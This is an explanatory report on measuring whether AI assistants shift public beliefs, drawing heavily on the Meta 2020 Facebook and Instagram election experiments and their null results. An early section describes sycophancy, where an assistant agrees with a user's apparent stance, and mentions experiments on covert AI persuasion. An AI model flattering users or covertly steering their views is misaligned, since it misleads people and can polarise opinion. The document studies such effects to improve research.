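# Designing credible independent studies of AI assistants' effects on public beliefs

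## What would it mean for an AI assistant to change public beliefs?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational AI product for the public, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Users type or speak requests, and the assistant replies with, for example, a recipe, computer code, a news summary or an answer about whether a vaccine is safe. A few assistants now answer questions for a large part of the world's population, and researchers, regulators and the companies that run them want to know whether the answers change what the public thinks. Research on this question builds on older studies of advertising, election campaigns and social media. Like social media research, it is difficult because the companies hold most of the evidence.

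AI assistants have a large number of users, though companies count them differently. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in late September. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) indicates that this is a monthly count, which, unlike OpenAI's, includes people who use the app less than once a week. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) also reports more than 1 billion monthly users for AI Mode, the conversational form of its search engine.

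Outside estimates can be much lower than the companies' own numbers. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares the companies' numbers with those of Sensor Tower, which measures use of every app with the same method. Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, the month Google announced 900 million. It estimated about 1.1 billion for ChatGPT and about 245 million for Claude. Adding these figures would count many people more than once, since one person may use several assistants.

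People also use assistants more as they get used to them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Over half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, so a study of English speakers would leave out most of them.

### Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour

A belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that unemployment rose last year. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, such as a tax or a candidate. Behaviour is what a person does, such as voting or buying a product. One can change without the others. Someone may learn from an assistant that crime has fallen and still want longer prison sentences, and someone who comes to favour a candidate may still not vote.

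The distinction between beliefs and attitudes matters for judging results as well as for measuring them. Researchers can check many beliefs against the facts, so they can often say whether an assistant has left its users better or worse informed. Attitudes can't be checked in this way. If an assistant makes its users two points more favourable to a wealth tax, the company and its critics may agree on the size of the change but disagree about whether it is a problem.

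### Influence with and without intent

Persuasion is deliberate when somebody sets up the assistant to move users towards a position. That somebody could be the company, an advertiser or a government that pressures the company. Most experiments on AI persuasion study deliberate persuasion because researchers can easily produce it by instructing a model to argue for a position.

An assistant can also shift opinion when nobody means it to. For example, a user might ask whether her country should build nuclear power stations. The reply may discuss accidents at length and mention carbon emissions only in its last line. It may give a wrong figure for construction costs or leave out waste storage. Or the assistant may agree with her because her wording suggests that she dislikes nuclear power, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. One such reply probably matters little, but the same model answers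 many users, so the same slant can recur across millions of conversations.

Emphasis alone can change what people choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who shopped by chat picked sponsored products more often than chance would predict, even when the chatbot only ranked those products higher. The researchers chose what to promote, but an unplanned ranking would presumably affect shoppers in much the same way.

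An average can hide the effects of sycophancy. Suppose an assistant moves supporters of a policy five points further in favour and an equal number of opponents five points further against. The public is now more divided, but the average attitude has not changed. Researchers who suspect sycophancy therefore have to look at the spread of opinion too.

### Three quantities

When people say that AI assistants change public opinion, they may have any of three quantities in mind.

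The *conversation effect* is how much a persuasive conversation changes the beliefs of the person who has it. Researchers typically measure it in a survey experiment, in which they recruit people, assign each one a message or a conversation, and question them about it, usually immediately afterward. The method is inexpensive and gives precise estimates, but it guarantees that the conversation takes place, whereas in ordinary life people may never have it.

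The *ordinary-use effect* is how much an assistant changes its users' beliefs in everyday use. It depends on the conversation effect and on how often users have such conversations. A person who uses an assistant for recipes and spreadsheets may never have one. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether people would agree to chat with a persuading bot if nobody paid them. To measure the ordinary-use effect directly, researchers need a field experiment, a randomised study in which people encounter the treatment in their daily lives.

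An assistant's effect on beliefs also depends on what the assistant replaces. If a user would otherwise have read a newspaper column that made the same case equally well, the assistant has had no net effect on that user's beliefs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) lists as an open question how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion, and for whom, which researchers need to know to get from effects per conversation to a net effect on society. Any claim about an assistant's effect therefore needs a stated comparison, which might be no assistant, a search engine, or the same assistant with different instructions.

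The *society-wide effect* is the change in beliefs across a whole population, including people who never use an assistant. Users talk to their families, journalists write about what assistants say, and campaigners react. Researchers call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Interference can make the society-wide effect larger or smaller than the ordinary-use effect.

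### An invented example

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering its centre, and a company that runs an assistant agrees to a trial with 10,000 of its adult users there. For three months, half of them get a version that makes the case for the charge whenever the subject comes up. The other half, the control group, keep the normal version, and their outcomes show what would have happened without the treatment. The researchers use random assignment, letting chance alone decide who gets which version, so any other differences between the groups should be due to chance. Before anyone sees the outcomes, the researchers preregister the trial by publishing a dated record of their hypotheses and planned analyses, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering comparison afterwards.

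At the end, everyone rates the charge from 0 to 100. Their answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points. The SD measures how far answers typically fall from the average, and for many kinds of data about two thirds of people are within one SD of it. Researchers often express a change as a fraction of the SD, called an SD effect, so that they can compare studies that used different scales.

Now suppose that a conversation in which the assistant makes the case for the charge really does raise a person's support by 10 points. That is a conversation effect of 0.4 SD, which is large for a single conversation about politics. Few people discuss road charges with an assistant, however. In the treatment group 6% have such a conversation. In the control group 1% do, because the normal version will also make the case for the charge if a user asks for it. The trial has therefore raised the share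 of people who have the conversation by 5 percentage points, and the average difference between the groups is

10 points × (0.06 − 0.01) = 0.5 points, or 0.02 SD.

This is the intent-to-treat effect, the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people received the treatment. Here it is also the ordinary-use effect of giving people the persuading version instead of the normal one. It is a twentieth of the conversation effect, without any error or concealment. Real trials can show a similar gap. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by 0.034 SD.

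Researchers can work backwards from the intent-to-treat effect. If they divide it by the difference in the share treated, they get the complier effect, the estimated effect on people who received the treatment because they were assigned to it:

0.5 points ÷ 0.05 = 10 points.

The division is valid only if the persuading version changes views through those conversations alone. If it also slants its answers about parking or air quality, the estimated effect of the road-charge conversations will include any shift those answers cause. The result also applies only to people who discussed the road charge because of the version they had. A survey experiment in which everyone has the conversation includes many people who would never have raised the subject, and they may react differently.

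A trial of 10,000 people is also too small. With *n* people in each group, chance alone typically makes the groups differ by about SD × √(2/*n*), which is called the standard error. In this trial that is 25 × √(2/5,000), or half a point, as large as the effect itself. Researchers report this uncertainty as a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Even if the trial's estimate exactly matched the true effect of 0.5 points, its interval would run from about −0.5 to 1.5.

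That range includes zero, so this is a null result, meaning that the researchers cannot distinguish the estimate from zero. A null result does not prove that the effect is zero, and in this example the true effect is not zero. Dividing by 0.05 also widens the interval, so the complier effect could lie anywhere between about −10 and 30 points. A newspaper might report that the assistant had no effect on opinion, even though the data were consistent with a conversation effect three times the true one.

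The minimum detectable effect is the useful figure to check before the trial. It is the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting. It equals about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.4 points here. The researchers would need roughly 39,000 people in each group to reduce it to half a point.

A half-point shift would change nothing in most referendums, but it could decide a very close one. Suppose the city has two million adults, half of them use the assistant, and the company gives all of those users the persuading version. About 50,000 more people would then have the conversation. If opinion follows a bell curve centred on 50, roughly 16% of these people started less than ten points below the midpoint, so nearly 8,000 would move from opposing the charge to supporting it.

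That sum still leaves out interference. Those 8,000 may win over their neighbours, or the charge's opponents may find out that the assistant has taken sides and gain support from the scandal. The trial would not capture either process properly, because its control group lives in the same city. If a woman in the treatment group persuades her husband, who is in the control group, the difference between the groups shrinks even though total support has grown.

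Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that effects on individuals may be too small for trials of social media to detect, even where effects on society are pronounced. A person who gives up a platform still lives among its users, like a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. This is a good reason not to treat a small estimate from such a trial as conclusive, but it isn't evidence of a large effect on society, which would have to be shown some other way.

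### Why independence matters

An outside research group could not run the trial above on its own, because it would have to change how the assistant behaves, choose at random which users get the changed version, and find out who went on to discuss the charge. The company can do all of this. It also has enough users, since the trial needs about 78,000 people, or about one in 15,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Academics usually have to recruit and pay their participants.

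Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, acknowledges that data on real-world use is held by "a handful of labs" and that the two options open to outsiders are insufficient. Outsiders can read the analyses that the labs publish, which often address the labs' own questions, or study public collections of conversations, which overrepresent casual use.

The company also has a stake in the answer. Evidence that an assistant misleads its users or tilts their politics could bring regulation. Evidence of influence can also be worth money, so the same finding might alarm a regulator and please an advertiser. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT's advertising business has reached an annualised $1 billion, and describes the product to advertisers under the heading "Where decisions take shape".

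The people who design a study can influence its result without falsifying data, because they decide which outcome to measure, for how long and against what comparison. These choices mattered a great deal in the road-charge example, where a three-month trial with 10,000 users was always likely to find no effect. Preregistration offers limited protection because, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, a company can try several designs in private and register only the one it prefers.

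Readers often cannot tell which researchers have ties to technology companies. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles on social media in leading journals for recent funding, collaboration or employment that linked an author to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, fewer than half of which disclosed them. A tie does not show that a result is wrong. Critics also have a stake, since an academic who has warned about a technology for years will not welcome a null result, but unlike the companies, they cannot cut off other researchers' access to the data.

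Outside researchers who want to randomise an AI assistant's real users need the consent of the company that runs it. Such a study is a platform-partnered experiment, and the largest so far is the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, which Meta's researchers ran jointly with outside academics. Researchers can also work without the company. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports an experiment in which the researchers built their own chatbot platform and recruited people to use it. They kept control of the experiment, but their results apply directly only to that chatbot.

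## How did Meta and outside academics set up the 2020 election study?

Facebook had already run one large election experiment with academics. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, it showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted, and withheld it from a small control group. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) matched users to public voting records and estimated that the reminders produced about 340,000 extra votes. Most of these came from users influencing their friends, a form of interference. Facebook did not ask the users for consent.

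In 2018 Facebook launched a plan to share data through Social Science One, an organisation meant to give academics "privacy-preserving access" to the platform, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *How did social media become dangerous for democracy* (2018). One large dataset covered how users viewed, clicked and shared links, but Facebook had accidentally left out every US user with no detectable political leaning, roughly half of the total, as the addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* explains. Researchers had used the data for two years when The New York Times published *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher in Italy, first caught the error, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). Engadget traces the discovery to a transparency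 report that Facebook had released a month earlier. Researchers who had only the flawed dataset could not have counted the missing users.

### The people and the money

As Reissman recounts in *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram…*, the 2020 study came about after Gary King and Nate Persily, the founders of Social Science One, recommended two colleagues to Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. The colleagues were Talia Stroud, a communication professor at the University of Texas at Austin, and Joshua Tucker, a politics professor at New York University. Both chaired advisory committees at Social Science One. They asked fellow members to join them, and nearly all agreed.

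The supplements to the project's papers describe its terms in detail. According to the supplement to Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Stroud and Tucker chose 15 other academics, and Meta could not veto their choices. They picked the original members for their expertise and earlier involvement with Social Science One, and added others when a paper needed particular skills.

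Meta's own research team grew to 16 researchers, two data engineers, a data scientist and three interns, according to the appendix to Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, won the survey contract through competitive bidding. NORC's *2020 Election Research Project* lists Facebook as the client.

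Meta paid for recruitment, data collection and participants' fees. The academics took no money from the company, including for student assistants or time off teaching. "It was crucial to our independence," Tucker told Kurt Wagner (2020), in *Facebook enlists researchers to study its impact on 2020 election*. They covered these needs with other funding. In the advertising paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) list several universities and about a dozen outside grants, from funders including the Knight, Hewlett and Charles Koch foundations. None of these funders had a role in the design or the analysis.

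Meta therefore did not control the academics' salaries or research budgets, but the study could not have happened without its money. In its 2020 announcement, Facebook said it was "investing significant resources" but did not give the cost.

### Who controlled each task

Facebook also said in the announcement that the academics had signed the same contract as other independent researchers who used its data, and that Social Science One had posted this contract on its website. According to the supplements, each paper had a few *core authors*, all academics from outside Meta, who held "control rights" over the analysis plan and the paper. If team members disagreed, the core authors had the final say.

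The table sets out the division of labour as the announcement and the supplements describe it.

| Task | Who did the work | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Academics proposed ideas; Meta's researchers advised on feasibility | Core authors, if the plan passed Meta's legal, privacy and feasibility reviews |
| Sample | Meta drew the sample and invited people; NORC surveyed them | Core authors, through the analysis plan |
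| Treatment | Meta changed participants' feeds | Core authors for the design; Meta for everything else on its platforms |
| Raw data | Meta held the platform data; NORC held names and matched voting records | Meta and NORC, each for the data it held |
| Analysis | Meta's researchers ran most first analyses; academics checked them and wrote some code | Core authors |
| Text | Academics wrote the drafts; Meta's researchers commented | Core authors; Meta could seek changes only to protect confidential or personal information |
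| Timing | Both teams planned the dates of surveys and treatments in advance | Core authors for publication |

The academics had the last word on most of these tasks, while Meta did much of the practical work.

### From questions to registered plans

The academics began meeting in March 2020, eight months before the election. They first collected ideas within the project's mandate to study the impact of Facebook and Instagram in the context of the election. Meta's researchers told them which designs were feasible and how the company could gather the data. Together they settled on four areas: knowledge and misperceptions, political polarisation, participation (including voting), and trust in democratic institutions. Academics then volunteered as core authors of particular papers, and the two teams drafted the analysis plans jointly.

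Meta carried out its legal, privacy and feasibility reviews at this stage, before anyone had analysed any data, so although it could turn down a proposal, it could not do so because of a result.

The team preregistered the plan for the advertising paper on 23 September 2020, a day before the treatments began. It kept its plans under embargo during the study and released them when the papers came out. Facebook said the team preregistered so that readers could check that nobody had hidden results.

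The supplement to the advertising paper shows how such a check works. The team updated the plan in May 2023, and the supplement lists every departure from it, so readers can see what is missing and judge the reasons for themselves. For instance, the team had planned to measure polarisation in attitudes towards protest and partisan violence, but the final survey had no room for the questions. The team also skipped a planned search for subgroups with unusual effects because they ran out of time.

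### Recruitment, pay and consent

Meta began with U.S. adults who had used Facebook or Instagram in the previous month. It divided the Facebook users into 621 groups by how often they logged in, their region, their predicted ideology and similar traits, and randomly selected people from each group at different rates. This method, called stratified sampling, let the researchers include extra people from groups that interested them, such as residents of swing states. In the second week they noticed that liberals were agreeing to take part more often than others, so they began inviting more moderates and conservatives.

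The invitation appeared at the top of a user's feed. Few people accepted it, as the figures from Allcott and colleagues show:

| Stage | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the invitation | 14,643,120 | 4,618,628 |
| Clicked on it | 988,247 | 531,164 |
| Consented | 193,880 | 135,688 |
| Completed the baseline survey | 75,276 | 47,659 |

Only about 1.3% of the Facebook users who saw the invitation consented, and about 0.5% completed the baseline survey. The researchers weighted the answers to match the sample to each platform's users on party, race, education and activity. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as an interest in political surveys. Allcott and colleagues caution that their estimates apply directly only to people who agreed to take part. NORC also recruited two comparison samples outside the platforms, one from its standing survey panel and one from a list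 of postal addresses.

Participants who completed every paid survey earned at least $55 over about six months. They read on the consent form that their feeds might change, for example with more or fewer political ads or less content from some friends. They did not learn which change they would get, or that some experiments specifically concerned political ads. They agreed to let the researchers link their survey answers to their 2020 activity on Facebook and Instagram and to public voting and donation records. Facebook promised not to use the combined data for advertising. Participants gave much fuller consent than in the company's emotional contagion study, published in 2014, for which it had altered users' feeds without asking them.

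In the deactivation experiment, one of the more demanding ones, users had to be willing to give up their account for either one week or six, without knowing which. They first ticked the weekly payments they would accept, knowing that their answers would not affect the offer. The researchers then offered them $25 a week, up to $150. Participants could also earn up to $90 by installing software that recorded which apps and websites they used, but not what they did there.

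Meta submitted the experiments to NORC's institutional review board, a committee that reviews the ethics of research on people, and the board approved them. The academics also worked with the boards at their own universities. Participants could leave at any time. They could withdraw their data until February 2023, when the team cut the links between survey answers and identities, according to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023).

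The researchers also had to avoid swaying the election they were studying. They calculated that even treatments as effective as real campaigns would shift at most 49 votes between candidates and raise turnout by at most 1,175 votes in the largest state. They also registered a stopping rule, modelled on clinical trials, to end any treatment that lowered voter registration or people's intention to vote by significantly more than five percentage points. When they checked on 26 October, the effects were well below these limits.

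### Changing the feeds

Just after the baseline survey, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of several treatments. There were seven treatments on Facebook, and the advertising paper covers two of them. In one, Meta replaced all of the participants' political ads with other ads. In the other, it removed only ads that advertisers had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters. Other papers cover changes to the feed, such as showing posts in chronological order.

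To protect participants, all the treatments removed something that earlier research had identified as possibly harmful, such as targeted ads, the ranking algorithm or the platform itself. The researchers therefore never set out to show people more of the suspect material, although Facebook's chronological feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources as a side effect, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

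Only Meta could make these changes, and it kept running its platforms for its own purposes during the study. The researchers had planned to remove political ads for the treatment group into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped showing political ads to anyone once voting was over. The control group then saw no political ads either, so the researchers had to end their comparison on 3 November. In the experiment on like-minded sources, a fault on Meta's servers briefly weakened the treatment on 2 and 3 November.

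### Who could handle the data

Meta collected the data on what people saw and did on its platforms, and NORC collected the survey answers. NORC also matched participants to voting and donation records, using names and addresses that the researchers never received. Meta committed never to hold the voter files itself. The academics had no direct contact with participants, and if a participant wrote to them, they passed the message to NORC.

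Meta's team wrote the code that turned raw platform data into variables such as "number of political posts seen", and the academics reviewed and approved it. Meta's researchers then ran most of the first analyses. To check the work, the academics read the code, sometimes wrote it themselves, and looked at anonymised samples or summary results while a Meta researcher shared a screen. Where possible, they also repeated the analyses on a secure system at Meta, using data without identifying information. If Meta could not share the data for an analysis in that form, the paper had to disclose this and explain why.

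These checks could catch a coding mistake or a misreported estimate. They offered less protection against errors in the data before it reached the academics, like the one that had spoiled the Social Science One dataset.

Some variables also depended on Meta's software. One program predicted users' ideology, and another labelled posts as "civic", meaning about politics or social issues. In a test on about 10,000 English-language posts, 83% of the posts that the second program labelled civic were civic, and it found 82% of all the civic posts. That is good enough for many purposes, but it makes any measure of how much politics people saw less accurate.

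An error in the advertising study shows that checking data can conflict with protecting privacy. The Instagram participants' records contained the wrong information about ads. By the time the team noticed, it had already cut the links between the study data and people's accounts, and it could recover the right information for only 13% of these participants. The error did not affect the estimated effects of removing ads, which did not use this information.

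### The final text and Meta's objections

The academics wrote the papers. Meta's researchers commented on drafts and appear as co-authors, but the core authors decided what to publish. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media and Democracy* (2023), released when the first papers came out, credits the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence". Their control over the text makes "intellectual" a fair description, but "operational" is harder to reconcile with the fact that Meta's staff delivered the treatments and prepared the platform data.

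Meta publicly agreed not to approve or reject papers based on their findings. It could read each paper before publication, but could object only to protect personal or confidential information. Facebook announced in 2020 that it could "remove" such information, whereas according to the supplements it could only request changes. Meta requested none for either the advertising paper or the paper on emotional state.

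Confidentiality can protect business information as well as users' privacy. Meta considers the number of minutes people spend on its platforms commercially sensitive and would not release it, so the advertising paper reports each person's use relative to the sample average. Readers can see that one participant used Facebook twice as much as another, but not how many hours either spent on it. The missing figures affect little in that paper, but they would be a bigger problem for a study of how much time people spend on a platform.

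### The independent observer

Facebook invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and report on it publicly. He took no pay from Meta, did not belong to the academic team and would not be an author of any of the papers. The terms allowed him to question everyone involved, join meetings and read project documents.

He used this access extensively. In an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he discussed 350 online meetings, two days of in-person meetings and 41 interviews. He also saw emails, successive versions of the governing documents, paper drafts and journal reviews. He began in June 2020, about three months after the academics first met, so he missed their earliest discussions. Few studies have had such an observer, and much of what outsiders know about the working relationship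 comes from him.

### Publication and access to the data

Wagner also described a rule that Meta employees outside the research team were not supposed to see the findings until shortly before publication, which meant a few weeks for the first four papers. The academics agreed not to present findings at conferences before the papers were out. The team later relaxed both restrictions because publication was taking so long.

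Facebook had expected the first papers in mid-2021 at the earliest. The first four came out on 27 July 2023, according to Iyer. Another followed in May 2024 and one more in December 2024. The advertising paper appeared as a working paper in May 2025, four and a half years after the election.

Other researchers can check the work because an archive at the University of Michigan released data from the study on the day the first papers came out, as announced in ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (2023). The archive's staff, rather than Meta, decide who may use the data, and approved researchers work with it inside a secure system. Applicants need approval from their own university's ethics board and must be studying elections or checking the original findings, because those are the uses participants agreed to.

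## What did the 2020 experiments find, and what do their null results show?

The team has published five sets of experiments conducted in the weeks around the election. The treatments greatly changed what people saw and did on the platforms, but had little detectable effect on their political attitudes. Beyond the feeds, the clearest effects were on how much people knew about the news and how much they took part in politics online.

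Many of the outcomes are measures of two kinds of polarisation. *Affective polarisation* is how much more favourably people view their own party than the other one. *Issue polarisation* is how closely their opinions on matters such as immigration and policing follow party lines. In the table, "significant" means that an estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero by the researchers' own test.

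| Treatment | Sample | Length | Effect on what people saw or did | Effect on what people thought or knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users | 3 months | On Facebook, 21% less time spent; share of posts from untrustworthy sources up 69%; share of uncivil posts down 43% | No significant change in polarisation or other key attitudes |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 Facebook users | 3 months | Share of political news down by more than half; posts from untrustworthy sources down 31% | Less news knowledge among participants; no significant change in attitudes |
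| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 Facebook users | 3 months | Like-minded sources' share of the feed down from 53.7% to 36.2% | No measurable change in eight sets of attitudes |
| Paid deactivation | 19,857 Facebook and 15,585 Instagram users | 5 weeks more than the control group | Daily use down about 83%; less political activity online | Less news knowledge on Facebook; no significant change in polarisation |
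| No political ads | 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users | 6 weeks | An average of 23 ads a week removed on Facebook and 6 on Instagram | No significant change in knowledge, attitudes or votes |

### Changed feeds, steady attitudes

Some critics wanted Facebook to show the newest posts first instead of letting an algorithm rank them. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this change in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation, according to Iyer, but found no significant change. The chronological feed did reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Participants who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time there than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram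 Research Election Study* (2023).

The chronological feed changed several things at once. Facebook's algorithm had been limiting posts from untrustworthy sources, and without it their share of the feed rose from 2.6% to about 4.4%. Political posts also became more common and uncivil posts less common. Some of these changes may have increased polarisation while others reduced it, so the null result doesn't show that each change was harmless by itself.

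In a second experiment, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed all reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds. Because resharing is how posts go viral, the researchers again expected polarisation to fall. It did not, but participants learned less about current events. Most political news in Facebook feeds arrives through reshares, so participants lost a lot of ordinary reporting along with the dubious posts. "More reshared content is actually from trustworthy than untrustworthy sources," Guess explained in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The loss of knowledge is clear among participants but less certain for Facebook users in general, because weighting the sample to resemble them makes the estimates less precise.

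*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* tested the fear that social media puts people in echo chambers, where they hear mostly from their own side and become more extreme. Meta's software predicted each participant's politics and, in the treatment group's feeds, lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups with the same politics. On a typical day, people in the control group saw 267 posts, including 143 from like-minded sources, while people in the treatment group saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources. More of the replacement posts came from sources in the political middle than from the other side. People in the treatment group also became more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they still saw.

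Seven of the eight estimated effects on attitudes were no larger than 0.03 SD. The eighth, 0.056 SD, was less precise. It suggested that people's votes and views of candidates had become slightly more aligned with their ideology, the opposite of what a critic of echo chambers would expect.

The deactivation experiment was the largest intervention. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited people who used Facebook or Instagram for more than 15 minutes a day. Meta paid one group to stay off the platform for six weeks and the control group to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison covers the five weeks before election day. Some people logged in anyway, so the researchers report complier effects.

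Facebook users in the control group spent about 43 minutes a day on the app. Users who left Facebook moved roughly a quarter of that time to Instagram, other social apps and news apps. They did not replace the political news they had lost, and they reported getting slightly less from television and online news outlets too. Their political participation fell by 0.167 SD, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Participation fell by 0.090 SD among users who left Instagram. Neither group became noticeably more or less likely to vote.

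Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on overall political knowledge, but this average combined two effects that partly offset each other. Knowledge of recent news fell by 0.098 SD, nearly a fifth of the gap between participants with and without a college degree. For example, fewer of those who left knew that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. They may also have become slightly better at spotting false claims, such as that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots, but this effect (0.042 SD) was not statistically significant. Facebook thus seems to have kept its users better informed about events, but it may also have led them to believe some false claims.

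In a journal article published in March 2026, Allcott and colleagues found that political advertising had no significant effect on any of the nine main outcomes. Campaigns showed most presidential ads to their own supporters. About 46% of the presidential ads that participants saw on Facebook asked for donations, and only 26% tried to persuade. Removing ads that mostly reach a campaign's own supporters, and often ask them for money, is unlikely to change many votes, so the null result is weak evidence of what a campaign aimed at undecided voters could achieve.

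The project also produced observational papers, which describe what circulated on the platforms without changing anything. One tracked political news links across 208 million US Facebook users. Of the widely shared links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false, 97% reached more conservatives than liberals, although such links were rare. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, by Appel, Kim and colleagues, found that 49 networks of accounts with concealed identities reached at least 37 million US Facebook users. Three networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached. Among study participants who saw any of this material before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they saw. These figures measure exposure and cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

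### What a confidence interval rules out

A summary of "no significant effect" is incomplete without the confidence interval, which shows how large an effect the study could have missed. Allcott and colleagues estimate that leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by 0.031 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.062 to just below zero. After adjusting for the number of outcomes they tested, they do not count this as significant.

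For scale, the researchers cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. The data are hard to reconcile with any value outside the interval. They therefore count against the idea that leaving Facebook for five weeks makes people more polarised, and against the idea that it reduces polarisation by more than 0.062 SD, about three years of national growth. A return to the polarisation levels of the 1990s would require a much larger reduction.

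The values inside the interval remain possible, including an effect too close to zero to matter. The estimate itself equals about a year and a half of national growth, and the largest reduction in the interval equals nearly three years. On a scale from 0 to 100 with an SD of 25, as in the road-charge example, the estimate is less than one point. A person would hardly notice such a shift in a friend, but it would be important if it lasted and spread across a country.

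The other experiments have similar ranges. The researchers who reduced like-minded posts say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight of their main outcomes. In the advertising study, the intervals exclude effects above 0.043 SD on polarisation, knowledge and trust in the election. They also exclude effects on turnout above about 0.7 percentage points. (The paper gives this limit as "0.0069 percentage points", but it measures turnout on a scale from 0 to 1.)

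Whether such limits are reassuring depends on how large an effect was expected. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, Eckles (2023) forecast the results before seeing them. Eckles, who worked for Facebook until 2017, expected no survey outcome to move by more than 0.02 SD. The standard errors turned out to be at least 0.01 SD, so the minimum detectable effect was at least 0.028 SD. Anyone who shared these expectations should have predicted mostly null results, even if all the effects were real.

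The null results could still prove a forecast wrong. Eckles had guessed that removing reshares would reduce affective polarisation by 0.02 SD. The interval among participants ran from a reduction of 0.005 SD to an increase of 0.030 SD, which excludes that guess. Eckles also points out a result that depends on weighting. Among participants, the chronological feed reduced news knowledge by 0.035 SD, with an interval from −0.061 to −0.008. Guess and colleagues report no significant change in political knowledge, but their main estimates are weighted to represent all users and are less precise.

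A small effect may also be worth paying for. In the working-paper version of the advertising study, Allcott and colleagues calculated how many votes a presidential campaign could have gained per $1,000 spent on ads. Their interval rules out more than 30 votes. An earlier study estimated that television ads gained about 6 votes per $1,000, so the Facebook ads could have been five times as effective per dollar or had no effect at all. Because the ads cost only about 2.5 cents per view, they could have had little influence on the election and still been a good purchase for a campaign.

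### The Trump vote and the problem of many tests

The most disputed number in the project comes from the deactivation experiment. Allcott and colleagues coded a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026 (95% confidence interval −0.046 to −0.005), so access to Facebook may have helped Trump.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe this as a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump, but the effect is measured in steps on the voting scale. Someone who switches from Trump to Biden moves two steps, so an average change of 0.026 could come from 1.3% of participants switching, or from 2.6% not voting when they would otherwise have voted for Trump. (Allcott and colleagues call these percentages of Trump voters, but their average covers all participants.) They estimate that Trump's share of the two-party vote in the sample fell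 by 1.16 percentage points. Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than one point each, so an effect of this size could matter if it held beyond the sample.

The result had a p-value of 0.015, which means that if leaving Facebook had no effect on votes, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 1.5% of the time. This is well below 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a result significant.

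The trouble is that the team tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, 16 in all. Suppose that none of the 16 effects was real. Each test would still have a 5% chance of looking significant, and if the tests were independent, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56.

A team that ignored this would report a false finding more often than not. Researchers therefore apply a *multiple-testing correction*, which makes the standard for statistical significance stricter as the number of tests grows.

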